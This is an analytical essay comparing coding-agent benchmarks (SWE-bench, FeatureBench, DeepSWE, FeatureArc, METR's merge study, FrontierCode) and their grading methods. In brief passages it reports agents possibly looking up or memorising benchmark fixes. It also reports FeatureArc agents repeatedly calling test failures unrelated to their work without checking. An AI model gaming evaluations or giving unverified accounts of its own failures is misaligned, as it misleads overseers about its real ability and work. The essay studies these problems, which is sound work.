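The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual was 20 points. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified and 92.2% on Multilingual, a gap of 3.3 points. The margin of error on that difference is about 3.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

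Claude Opus 5, released a month later, has a larger gap. It scores 97.0% in Vals AI's run of SWE-bench Verified. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*, a page that collects published results, lists it at 89.5% on the Multilingual tasks. Different harnesses may explain some of this 7.5-point difference. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 96.6% on the Multilingual tasks, almost level with the best Verified score of any model. For the leading models, the 20-point gap has therefore shrunk to between zero and eight points.

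Part of that was inevitable, because two scores close to 100% can't be far apart. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed about 1.5 times as often on the Multilingual tasks as on the Python ones, and Mythos 5 about 1.7 times as often. Agents have improved greatly in every language, but Mythos 5's relative disadvantage outside Python was about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. That disadvantage may come from differences in how the two benchmarks chose their tasks.

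Fable 5.2's result shows that an agent can solve most of the Go tasks. Fable 5.2 failed about ten tasks on average, and even if all ten were in Go, it would still have solved 76% of the Go tasks, twice the share that Li and colleagues' model solved.

It may have remembered some of the fixes or looked them up, since access to the fixes had widened Opus 4.8's lead on this benchmark in Cursor's tests. Opus 5's near-perfect score on SWE-Bench Pro V2 is stronger evidence, because lookup was blocked and the benchmark includes tasks from flipt, which is written in Go.

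Smaller and cheaper models remain well behind. LLM Reference lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash at 81.0% and two IBM models at 41.9% and 30.8%. A company that runs a small model on its own Go code can't assume the gap has closed for that model too.

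## Building features instead of fixing bugs

An agent fixing a bug can reproduce the fault, trace it to the code that causes it, and roughly test the fix by checking that the fault is gone. A request for a new feature gives the agent no fault to trace. As Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RACE-Bench*, the agent has to work out what the program should do, decide where the new code belongs, and keep everything else working. Several designs may be equally good, and the new code often spans more files than a bug fix does.

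Bug fixes make up 87% of SWE-bench Verified, so near-perfect scores there are weak evidence that agents can build something new.

### What the tests have to call

Features are harder to grade than bug fixes because developers can design them in different ways. One task in *FeatureArc*, a benchmark by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), involves a program whose app.run() function starts a long-running job and returns an identifier. The next request is for a way to start a job and wait for it to finish, and the project's developers added a function called app.runAndWait(). An agent might reasonably call it app.runSync() instead, or give app.run() a new "wait" option. A hidden test that calls app.runAndWait() would crash on both versions, although either would give users what they wanted.

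Task writers can prevent this by specifying the interface, meaning the function's name, inputs and return value. Wang, Wu and colleagues do this for every request, and also list any constants and error messages that the tests need. Task writers can instead test only outward behaviour, through something that already exists or that the request names. If users want an existing command to accept a new file format, the test can run that command on such a file and check the output. The agent can then structure the internal code in any way.

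Both solutions have drawbacks. An agent that is given the name and inputs of runAndWait doesn't have to design that part itself. Behavioural tests let the agent choose its own design, but someone usually has to write them specially, because a project's own tests often call internal functions.

### Three meanings of "feature"

Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and a subset of SWE-Gym consist mainly of bug fixes. The other three consist mainly of features, but their builders chose the tasks in very different ways:

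- **FEA-Bench**, from 2025, has 1,401 tasks based on pull requests that add new components, such as functions or classes. The agent receives the signatures of these components (their names and inputs) and a description of each.
- **FeatBench** has 156 tasks based on pull requests that change existing functions without adding or deleting any. A model turns the pull request into a written request with no hints about the code.
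- **FeatureBench** has 200 tasks in which the builders deleted working code and the agent has to write it again. Most tasks supply the signatures.

Shayanfar and colleagues measured the reference patches in three ways. Spread is based on how much of the project's folder structure a patch reaches. Centrality combines how many other parts of the project are connected to the changed code, how often developers have recently edited it, and how complex it is. Novelty is the share of changed lines that are additions:

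**novelty = lines added / (lines added + lines deleted)**

A patch that adds 90 lines and deletes 10 has a novelty of 0.9. FeatureBench's patches have a novelty close to 1 because restoring deleted code mostly adds lines. FeatBench's patches are more like the bug fixes in SWE-Gym. Every pair of benchmarks differed clearly on at least two of the three measures, so an agent that scores high on one feature benchmark may not score high on another.

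The researchers also ran six agents on all the tasks. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, solved 1,083 of them, or 44%. Its successful patches were usually larger than the human ones on FeatBench, about the same size on FEA-Bench and smaller on FeatureBench. The signatures in FEA-Bench may have kept the agent close to the human design, but the researchers didn't test the same tasks with and without them. On FeatureBench, comments and documentation make up a third of the reference lines, and an agent can pass the tests without restoring them.

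Shayanfar and colleagues pooled the results of the five benchmarks to study what makes a task hard, and more than half of the tasks come from FEA-Bench. They don't report a separate success rate for FEA-Bench, so it's unclear whether adding a component was harder for these agents than changing one.

### FeatureBench: deleting code and asking for it back

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureBench*, wanted tasks larger than a single pull request, since developers often build a feature over months in many small changes. They start from a test file instead and work backwards to the code it tests:

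1. They choose a test file for one feature and five other test files from the same project.
2. They run all six and record which functions call which others.
3. A model reads the feature's test file and separates the functions it is testing from those that merely help to run the test.
4. Starting from the tested functions, a program follows the recorded calls. It keeps any function that the other five test files also use and deletes the rest.
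5. The program checks that the feature's tests now fail and the other tests still pass. It then restores the deleted code and checks that everything passes.

The prompt describes each missing function, its inputs and outputs, and where the tests will look for it. Most of this text comes from the original documentation, and a model writes any descriptions the documentation lacks. The only manual step is working out how to install each project, which takes about three minutes.

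This method produces much larger tasks than SWE-bench. In tasks where the agent works inside the existing project, the average reference patch has 790 lines in 16 files, compared with 33 lines in two files for SWE-bench. The agent must also pass about 63 fail-to-pass tests, compared with nine in SWE-bench.

In the first FeatureBench experiments, Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, solved 11.0% of the 200 tasks, and GPT-5.1-Codex, running in Codex, solved 12.5%. Opus 4.5 solved 5.2% of the tasks from projects that also appear in SWE-bench, although it solved 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified, so unfamiliar projects don't explain the low scores.

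Many failed patches partly worked. Opus 4.5's patches passed an average of 43% of each task's fail-to-pass tests, whereas few failed patches in the first SWE-bench experiments came close to passing. Opus 4.5's most common error was using a name that Python couldn't find, often because the agent had edited one file without making the matching change in another. It also guessed the names or inputs of functions in other files instead of opening the files to check.

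Newer models do better, but most of their published scores are for FeatureBench Lite, a random sample of 30 tasks. LiberCoders' *FeatureBench* page, which the benchmark's developers maintain, lists results from May 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 leads with 46.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 26.7% each. Opus 4.7 solved 14 of the 30 tasks, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 30% to 64%.

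The sample also seems easier than the full set. Opus 4.5 solved 20% of the sample but only about 11% of all 200 tasks. If Opus 4.7's score fell by the same proportion, the model would solve about a quarter of the full set.

A July experiment did use all 200 tasks, though not with one of the strongest models. In *CodeSpec*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro plan each feature as a chain of connected functions, then turn the plan into checks to run while working. Some checks tested whether the functions existed and passed data to each other, and others tested whether the feature behaved as planned. The agent solved 28 tasks (14.0%), compared with 25 for mini-SWE-agent and 23 for Claude Code. The gain was clearer in the share of tests passed, which rose from 43.4% with mini-SWE-agent to 49.9%. Better planning therefore helped the agent complete more of each feature, but seldom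 turned a failed task into a solved one.

### RACE-Bench: scoring the plan as well as the patch

Liu, Zhao and colleagues scored agents' reasoning as well as their patches on 528 feature requests from the 12 projects in SWE-bench. They started with 14,333 merged pull requests that had tests and a linked issue, and used a model to pick out those that added features. After they checked that the tests ran properly, 580 tasks remained. Another model then audited the answer keys and rejected 52.

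Each answer key covers four stages: understanding the request, finding the files, listing the functions to add or change, and breaking the job into steps. The researchers remove one file's changes at a time from the reference patch and rerun the tests. If a test fails, they mark the file as necessary. Otherwise they mark it as optional, as they would a changelog.

They then compare the agent's reasoning with the key. Recall is the share of the key's items that the agent covers, and over-prediction measures how much it includes that isn't in the key. The three agents they tested with a DeepSeek model identified the general aim of most requests, but their recall dropped as the stages became more concrete. Compared with successful patches, those that failed the tests had 35.7% lower recall and 94.1% higher over-prediction.

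These results fit with the FeatureBench errors, but each key describes only the design the developers chose. An agent with a different, equally good design would get low recall and high over-prediction. DeepSeek also helped write the keys, so agents using a DeepSeek model may match their wording more easily than other agents.

The resolve rates, from 29% to 70% depending on the agent, are much higher than FeatureBench's, probably in part because the agents could see the fail-to-pass tests. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues gave agents the tests on FeatureBench Lite, GPT-5.1-Codex solved 19 of the 30 tasks instead of 6, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 18 instead of 3. The tests specify exactly which names and results are required, and an agent can keep correcting its patch until they pass. Developers who write their tests first could give an agent the same help, but most people requesting a feature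 don't have tests.

### SWE-bench Pro: longer changes with detailed instructions

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor to SWE-bench, with larger changes and more languages. Its public set has 731 tasks, including bug fixes and features, in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The reference patches average 120 lines across five files and the prompts average 4,614 characters, according to a Datacurve blog cited by Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. The prompts are long because they include requirements and interface details, which should stop the tests from rejecting a patch over an arbitrary name.

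OpenAI reports that the best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Faulty tests and copied fixes affected that figure, but even without access to the fixes, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 73.0%, about 50 points above the earliest score.

Harnesses may account for some of the rise too. CAIS found that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a simple harness with only a command line. The gap was 15 points for the small model GPT-5.4-nano and four points for the full GPT-5.4. In Codex, GPT-5.4-nano scored 52.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 54.7%, so by spring 2026 the benchmark hardly separated them.

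Claude Opus 5 got a near-perfect score on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version of the benchmark. This suggests that the best agents no longer have serious trouble with changes of around a hundred lines when the instructions are complete, although the model may have memorised some of the fixes.

### DeepSWE: short requests and behavioural tests

Datacurve released DeepSWE in May 2026. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's 113 tasks come from 91 active projects in five programming languages, and people wrote the tasks from scratch without submitting the solutions to the projects. Agents therefore can't find the answers in the projects' history, and they have no internet access while they work.

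According to Machine Herald, the requests average 2,158 characters, less than half the length of a SWE-bench Pro prompt, while the reference patches average 668 lines across seven files, more than five times the length of SWE-bench Pro's. The tests check the behaviour described in the request and, according to Datacurve's description of the dataset, accept any working solution regardless of its internal names.

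GPT-5.5 led the first results with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 28%. Datacurve ran each model four times on every task and reported margins of four or five points, which cover the variation between runs. If the 113 tasks are also a sample of all the features someone might request, the margin on a score of 70% is about eight points.

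Within a week, June Kim had run each task's tests on that task's reference solution for *Auditing DeepSWE* (2026). The check took under an hour and cost less than a dollar. All 113 solutions failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when rerun alone. The cause could be a faulty task, an unreliable test, or a software package that had changed since Datacurve built the task.

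Four impossible tasks would cap the score at 96.5%, so this fault can't explain most of the agents' failures. Kim objected more broadly that Datacurve should have published this basic check before releasing the benchmark. Kim had also confirmed only one task as original, by searching the project it came from.

In June, Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) fixed some problems caused by changes in software packages, removed unreliable tests and began grading each patch in a separate, clean environment. The company also searched the source projects and found no merged code similar to its tasks. Most scores moved by a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. GPT-5.5 fell to 67%, and the newly released Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 70%. Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $21.63 per task, compared with $7.23 for GPT-5.5.

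These changes didn't address whether the tests check enough. Yao and colleagues later found DeepSWE patches that passed the tests despite violating stated requirements, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

Meta's Muse Wonder Full currently leads with 79.0%, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon has 77.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 has 74.3% and GPT-6 Astra has 74.1%. The top ten entries are within about six tasks of each other, and the companies used different harnesses, so the order may mean little. The best score has risen by nine points since May, much more slowly than SWE-bench Pro's did, although it started much higher.

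### Size, vagueness or novelty

Feature tasks tend to involve more code, leave more decisions to the agent and require it to build something new. Any of these could make them harder than bug fixes. The table compares average task size in four benchmarks, with prompt lengths for SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE converted at six characters per word.

| Benchmark | Lines changed | Files changed | Prompt length | Best recent score |
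|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 33 | 1.7 | 195 words | 97.0% (Verified) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 120 | 5 | About 770 words | 99.4% (V2) |
| DeepSWE | 668 | 7 | About 360 words | 79.0% |
| FeatureBench | 790 | 15.7 | 4,818 words | 46.7% (30 tasks); 14.0% (all 200) |

Scores are lower on the benchmarks with larger patches, but patch size doesn't fully explain the difference. DeepSWE and FeatureBench have patches of similar length, yet GPT-5.5 solved about 70% of DeepSWE and only 8 of the 30 tasks (27%) in FeatureBench Lite. Even with so small a sample, its true success rate on FeatureBench is unlikely to be above 44%. The two evaluations used different harnesses, but with recent models, changing the harness usually makes a much smaller difference than this.

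Short prompts can't explain the gap either, because FeatureBench's prompts are about 13 times as long as DeepSWE's. The tests may explain more of it, since a FeatureBench patch has to reproduce many functions exactly as the project's own tests expect, across twice as many files as a DeepSWE patch, which only has to behave as the request describes.

*SWE-Nexus* provides the best evidence on task size because it varies size while building every task the same way. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026) took working projects and emptied the functions that certain test files use, leaving the names and inputs in place. Each of the 600 tasks involves one to nine test files. Easy tasks have at most three test files and 300 changed lines, while hard ones have at least seven test files or 1,000 changed lines.

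Twelve models run in Claude Code resolved an average of 55.2% of easy tasks, 20.4% of medium ones and 7.4% of hard ones. Claude Opus 4.8, the best overall, resolved 80.4%, 32.9% and 17.3%, respectively. Four attempts at each hard task raised the average only to 10.2%, so bad luck on a single run wasn't the main problem.

Some of this drop would happen even if no part of a large task were harder than a small one. Suppose a task has k parts and an agent gets each part right with probability q, independently of the others. Then:

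**chance of solving the whole task = q^k**

With q = 0.75, the agent would solve 56% of two-part tasks, 24% of five-part tasks and 10% of eight-part tasks. These numbers are close to the measured averages if we count each test file as a part and use the midpoint of each level's range.

But if this model were right, the agent would complete about 75% of the work at every level. When Yu, Miao and colleagues gave partial credit for each test passed, weighted by the amount of code behind it, the average score fell from 69.3% on easy tasks to 50.0% on medium ones and 28.1% on hard ones. So larger tasks had more parts, and the agent was also less likely to complete each part.

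One reason could be that several parts depend on the same function, so a single mistake in it breaks them all. Another could be that every task had the same limit of 200 turns and 110 minutes, which left less time for each part of a large task. Models also wrote the descriptions, and they had more chances to omit something the tests require when a description was longer.

Missing information matters less in some other experiments. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues removed the interface details from FeatureBench Lite, GPT-5.1-Codex lost one of its six solved tasks and Gemini 3 Pro lost two of its three. When a senior engineer revised the 30 prompts, GPT-5.1-Codex solved one more task and Gemini's total didn't increase. These samples are too small to measure the effect precisely, but they suggest that poor descriptions don't cause most of the failures on FeatureBench.

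The much larger gain from showing agents the tests is harder to interpret. The tests supply missing details, but they also show when the code is wrong, so they would help even an agent that had misread a clear prompt.

*FeatureArc* helps to separate these explanations. Wang, Wu and colleagues examined the first failed check in 60 cases where an agent's own tests had covered every stated requirement and passed, yet the hidden tests failed. The specifications stated the expected behaviour explicitly in 34 cases and implied it in 12 more. In the other 14, it followed from the existing code. The agents therefore had enough information in all 60 cases but misread or overlooked it, and their own tests often contained the same mistake. One researcher made these judgements, so another reviewer might have found a few requirements less obvious.

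In the comparison of five benchmarks, agents often solved tasks whose patches almost only added lines or mostly deleted them. They failed more often when the patch had a more even mix of added and deleted lines. Fitting new behaviour into old code may therefore be harder than writing a separate component, although the analysis doesn't adjust for other differences between the tasks.

FeatureBench's results suggest the opposite. In a minority of its tasks, the agent has to write the feature without seeing the surrounding project. GPT-5.1-Codex solved 5.9% of these, compared with 13.9% of the tasks inside a project. Judging from the percentages, there are only 34 tasks without a project and the model solved two of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

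*FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can set up the environment that software runs in, found a larger gap. On average, seven models repaired 82.0% of faulty set-ups but succeeded in only 51.3% of tasks that required building a new one. Every model did better at repairs. This is configuration work, and new set-ups may have required more of it than repairs did, but the result supports the idea that a task is easier when the agent starts with something nearly right.

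Novelty can also mean that a model never saw the solution in training. This kind of novelty doesn't seem to explain the low FeatureBench scores, because the deleted code is public. Opus 4.5's results there also depended very little on the code's age, but fell as more code was missing. Agents do much better on DeepSWE than on FeatureBench, even though DeepSWE's tasks were original.

Size has the strongest support of the three explanations. No published experiment has varied size, request detail and test strictness separately on the same features, so nobody can say how much each contributes.

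### Building on earlier mistakes

Developers often build large features in stages, and *FeatureArc* has agents do the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues found 73 features in the histories of 53 projects and divided each feature into two to ten stages. The agent receives one request at a time and builds on its own earlier code. Hidden tests check every stage, but the agent doesn't see the results. The median stage changes 426 lines, and the median complete feature changes 1,453.

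Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6% of the first stages but completed only 49.3% of the features. Across all ten agents, the figures were 62.7% and 28.5%. The agents completed 44.4% of the two-stage features but only 1.5% of those with five or more stages.

The later stages weren't necessarily harder in themselves. As long as an agent had passed every earlier stage, its chance of passing the next one stayed between 67% and 78%, with no downward trend. After a failed stage, agents passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour only 22.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% after a successful one. Some of this gap would exist anyway, because stronger agents pass more often at every stage, as do agents working on easier features. But when the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, the pass rate was still 72.6% after a success and 29.0% after a failure.

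The logs show that earlier defects contributed to 72.9% of the later failures. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed that anything was wrong. Its own tests were little help, because 52.7% of the stages that ended with them passing also passed the hidden tests, as did 45.2% of those that ended with them failing. When their tests failed, agents usually decided that the failure was unrelated to their work. They made this claim 321 times, but they had first run the same test on the code from before the stage in only 23 of those cases.

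When agents noticed an earlier error, they repaired it in 34 of 50 cases. This suggests that a person who checked each stage and reported failures could prevent many later failures. *FeatureArc* doesn't test this, because its agents worked without feedback. Of the 525 runs in which an agent failed at least one stage, only 14 ended with a complete, working feature.

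## Whether maintainers would merge the code

A patch can pass every hidden test even though no maintainer would merge it. It might duplicate code already in the project, break the naming rules, or rewrite a file unrelated to the issue. Maintainers will have to read and repair the code for years, so they often ask the contributor for changes before merging it. The resolve rates for SWE-bench, FeatureBench and DeepSWE don't account for this review.

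METR and Cognition have both tried to measure whether maintainers would merge agents' code. METR asked maintainers to review agents' patches much as they would review anyone else's. Cognition had maintainers write down their standards in advance so that a program can apply them to any number of patches.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For its study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supplied 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Agents passed the tests about as often on these 95 as on the full set, so the sample doesn't look unusually easy or hard. The changes are small, with human patches averaging about 17 lines.

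The agents' patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which Epoch AI had already run on the benchmark. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, all but 31 of which had passed the hidden tests, along with 47 human patches that the projects had merged.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state before the fix, and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an agent had written the patch. The maintainers never saw two models' patches for the same issue in the same round. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable.

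METR made allowances for the agents by deleting debugging files they had left behind and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. The review was also less realistic because the projects' automatic checks could not run on such old versions of the code. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests, and the maintainers judged the rest by reading the code.

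### Allowing for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, or 32 of the 47, although their own projects had merged every one. Reviewers disagree with each other, and a project's standards can change. An agent whose patches were all as good as the human ones would therefore score about 68%, so METR divides by that figure:

**adjusted merge rate = share of agents' patches accepted / share of human patches accepted**

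If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted rate is 34 / 68 = 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

Together, the five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. Before the adjustment, the merge rate was 35 points lower on average, or about 21% of all attempts. Dividing by 0.68, as before, raises it to 31%, about 25 points below the test score. METR reports a gap of 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

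The correction assumes that maintainers reject good patches from agents as often as they reject good patches from people, and that they never accept a bad one. It may also make the agents' adjusted rate slightly too low, because a maintainer could have recognised a human patch as code already in the project and accepted it more readily, which would make 68% too high.

METR's standard error also leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With 32 acceptances out of 47, the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Using those two values gives a gap of 17 or 30 points, so there is a gap, but its size is uncertain. The gap also appeared in all three projects, including 18 points in scikit-learn and 23 in Sphinx.

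METR also applied a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The agents' success rate was still roughly half their pass rate on the tests, so it is unlikely that the maintainers were mostly rejecting good patches over minor polish.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this with the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue where a patch worth merging had failed the tests. Aggarwal and Hu found that many failed patches pass once the tests are loosened. Both findings may be right, because one issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and a patch can be correct without being good enough to merge.

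### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejected patches into those that did not fix the problem, those that broke other code, and those that worked but fell short on code quality, for example by being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. The proportions varied by model.

| Model | Tasks passing the tests, of 95 | What the reviews showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | The starting point for the comparison |
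| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more patches accepted, but also more rejected because they did not fix the problem |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more accepted; many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |

By test results alone, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look almost identical. A project choosing between them would have learned more from the reviews.

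Maintainers rejected some passing patches for not fixing the reported problem, which means the tests checked too little. Stronger tests, like those of Yu and colleagues, would therefore close part of the gap METR found. They wouldn't catch working patches that maintainers don't want to look after.

METR also asked whether tests exaggerate progress over time. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the true difference could be zero. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. METR calls the evidence that tests exaggerate progress weak, and five models from one period are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

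The study doesn't show that agents can't write code that maintainers want. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comment, whereas people usually revise a patch after feedback. METR expects better prompting to remove many of the quality problems. The study also used a single harness, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. For Opus 5, which scored 97% on the same benchmark, the gap between passing the benchmark and writing code that maintainers would merge may therefore be smaller or of a different kind. METR thinks the result makes one of its earlier findings, that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, slightly less surprising.

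### How FrontierCode turns a review into a score

Hiring four maintainers again for every new model is impractical because their time is expensive. Cognition instead had more than 20 maintainers write the tasks for FrontierCode, using 36 open-source projects that they maintain. The first version, from June 2026, has 150 tasks. Each prompt contains a short request, about a third as long as one in SWE-Bench Pro, and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The agent has to work out the rest from the code, as an outside contributor would.

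Each task has its own list of criteria, called a rubric. Cognition checks them in six ways:

| What the criterion covers | How the grader checks it | When the patch passes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs hidden tests | All of them pass |
| Correct behaviour where designs can vary | A model first adapts the tests to the patch | The adapted tests pass |
| Existing features, build and formatting | Runs the project's own commands | They finish without an error |
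| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the old code | They fail |
| Scope | Checks which files changed, by how much and where | The edits stay within the limits |
| Readability and conventions | A model reads the patch with a question from the maintainer | The model's rating is high enough |

The maintainer marks each criterion as blocking or non-blocking. A blocking criterion is one whose failure would stop the merge by itself, such as wrong behaviour, slow code or edits to files that the task should leave alone. Non-blocking criteria cover things a reviewer would like but could live without, and each carries a weight. The score for one run is:

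- **0**, if the patch fails any blocking criterion
- **weight of the criteria met / total weight**, if it passes all of them

Cognition runs each model five times and averages the results. A run that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. If a model fails a blocking criterion in three of its five runs on a task, and meets 90% and 70% of the rubric by weight in the other two, its score is (0 + 0 + 0 + 90 + 70) / 5 = 32%. Its pass rate, the share of runs that clear every blocking criterion, is 40%. The score cannot exceed the pass rate, so a model that scores 45% met the maintainers' minimum in at least 45% of its runs.

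FrontierCode's blocking criteria include ordinary tests of behaviour, so a zero may mean either that the code doesn't work or that a maintainer would dislike it. METR's study separates these two problems.

Three of the grading methods address problems in earlier benchmarks. The first requires the agent's own tests to fail on the old code, because a test that passes both before and after the fix hasn't detected the bug. This rule is easy to apply, but it can't catch a test based on the agent's misunderstanding of the request, which was the common fault in *FeatureArc*. A test that always fails would also satisfy the rule, unless another criterion requires the same test to pass on the finished patch.

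Limits on scope can specify which files the agent may change, cap the number of changed lines, or require an edit to stay inside a particular function, as checked by a model. Behavioural tests cannot enforce these limits, because a needless reorganisation usually leaves the program's output unchanged.

The adapted tests are meant to stop the grader from rejecting a good patch over an arbitrary name, as happened with get_annotation in the pylint task. Cognition's tool, mutagent, has a model make small changes to the tests, or to the code around them, to fit the names and wording the agent chose. The tests then run as usual. If the model changes too much, a wrong patch can pass, as happened with some of the tests that Aggarwal and Hu loosened.

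To find such mistakes, each task's author tries to get a good score with a wrong or unfinished patch, as a lazy programmer might. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference patch, to see whether the rubric unfairly rejects it. Four more patches are meant to receive different scores between 0 and 100%. The experienced leader of the author's group and a Cognition researcher then review the task.

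Cognition says FrontierCode's grading is 81% better than SWE-Bench Pro's, but it describes this figure in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives. Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests misjudged about 32% of patches. If the 81% covers both kinds of error and Cognition counted them much as Datacurve did, about 6% of FrontierCode's verdicts would be wrong.

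### One function for printing warnings

The task that Cognition describes in most detail comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings in many places, each with its own code for doing so. The maintainer wants a single function, LOG_WARNING(), to handle them all. It should add the prefix "warning:" and send the text to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems, whether or not the user has asked for detailed messages.

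The agent has to find every warning in the project and replace the old code with a call to the new function. The difficulty lies in warnings that run over several lines. Calling LOG_WARNING() for each line would print the prefix again every time. The maintainer's solution is to call it once and pass it the whole message:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

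Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the function for the first line and sent the others straight to standard error, which C++ calls std::cerr:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions show the user the same text and would pass any test of the program's output. But if a developer later changes LOG_WARNING() to send warnings to a file, the first line of the message will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. Preventing that kind of inconsistency is the usual reason for having one function.

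The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so Opus 4.8 scores zero for such a patch however good the rest of it is. The request supports that decision, because it was for the new function in every warning, and a second line is part of the warning. But a reviewer could point out the mistake in one sentence, and the agent could correct it in a minute or two. The example shows why tests aren't enough and how harsh the scoring can be.

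### The scores, and why they don't form a series

Cognition grouped the first version's 150 tasks into three overlapping sets. Diamond contains the 50 hardest tasks, Main contains the 100 hardest, and Extended contains all 150. Opus 4.8 had the best score on each set at launch. On Diamond, it scored 13.4%, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 4.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Claude Fable 5 came out the same month and scored 29.3%, compared with the same 13.4% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

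The next version, 1.1, distinguishes ordinary internet use from looking up the solution, and gives zero to runs flagged for looking it up, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and gave scores on both versions. The latest result in the table comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| 2026 | Task set | Model | Score |
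|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1.0 Diamond (50 hardest) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| June | 1.0 Main (100 hardest) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| June | 1.0 Extended (all 150) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| June | 1.0 Diamond | Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% |
| October | 1.1 Main | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| October | 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| November | 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

The headline figure of 13.4% covers only the 50 hardest tasks, while 54.6% and 45.5% are the same model's scores on different sets of tasks. The three figures therefore don't show that agents improved fourfold and then got worse.

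The choice of tasks alone can change a score by more than any of these steps. The June sets overlap, so their scores give a rough estimate of how Opus 4.8 did on each third of the benchmark. It scored 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. Its averages of 34.3% over the hardest 100 and 51.8% over all 150 imply that it scored about 55% on the next 50 and about 87% on the easiest 50. The last two figures are approximate because Cognition reports each model's score at its best reasoning effort, which may differ between sets.

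The same arithmetic weakens Cognition's claim that FrontierCode is harder for agents than DeepSWE even though its patches are smaller, which would mean that high standards make a task hard without making it large. The claim holds for Diamond and Main. But over all 150 tasks, Opus 4.8 scores 51.8%, not far below its 59% on DeepSWE, and FrontierCode's partial marks for style lower its scores a little further. Still, FrontierCode's much smaller changes are about as difficult as DeepSWE's, so its standards probably account for some of the difficulty.

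A few comparisons are sound. Fable 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on the same 50 tasks within weeks. On the Main set, the best score rose from 34.3% in June to 54.6% in October, even though the stricter rule on internet use should have lowered the later score. But with 100 tasks, the margin of error on a score near 50% could be as much as ten points, so Opus 5.5's small lead over GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1 (54.6% against 53.3%) may well be due to chance.

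### What version 2.0 asks for

The new version draws on 55% more projects and adds tasks that involve fixing security problems and making programs faster. Compared with version 1.1, its reference patches change 67% more files and 89% more lines, in projects that are 25% larger. Each task also has 43% more blocking criteria on average.

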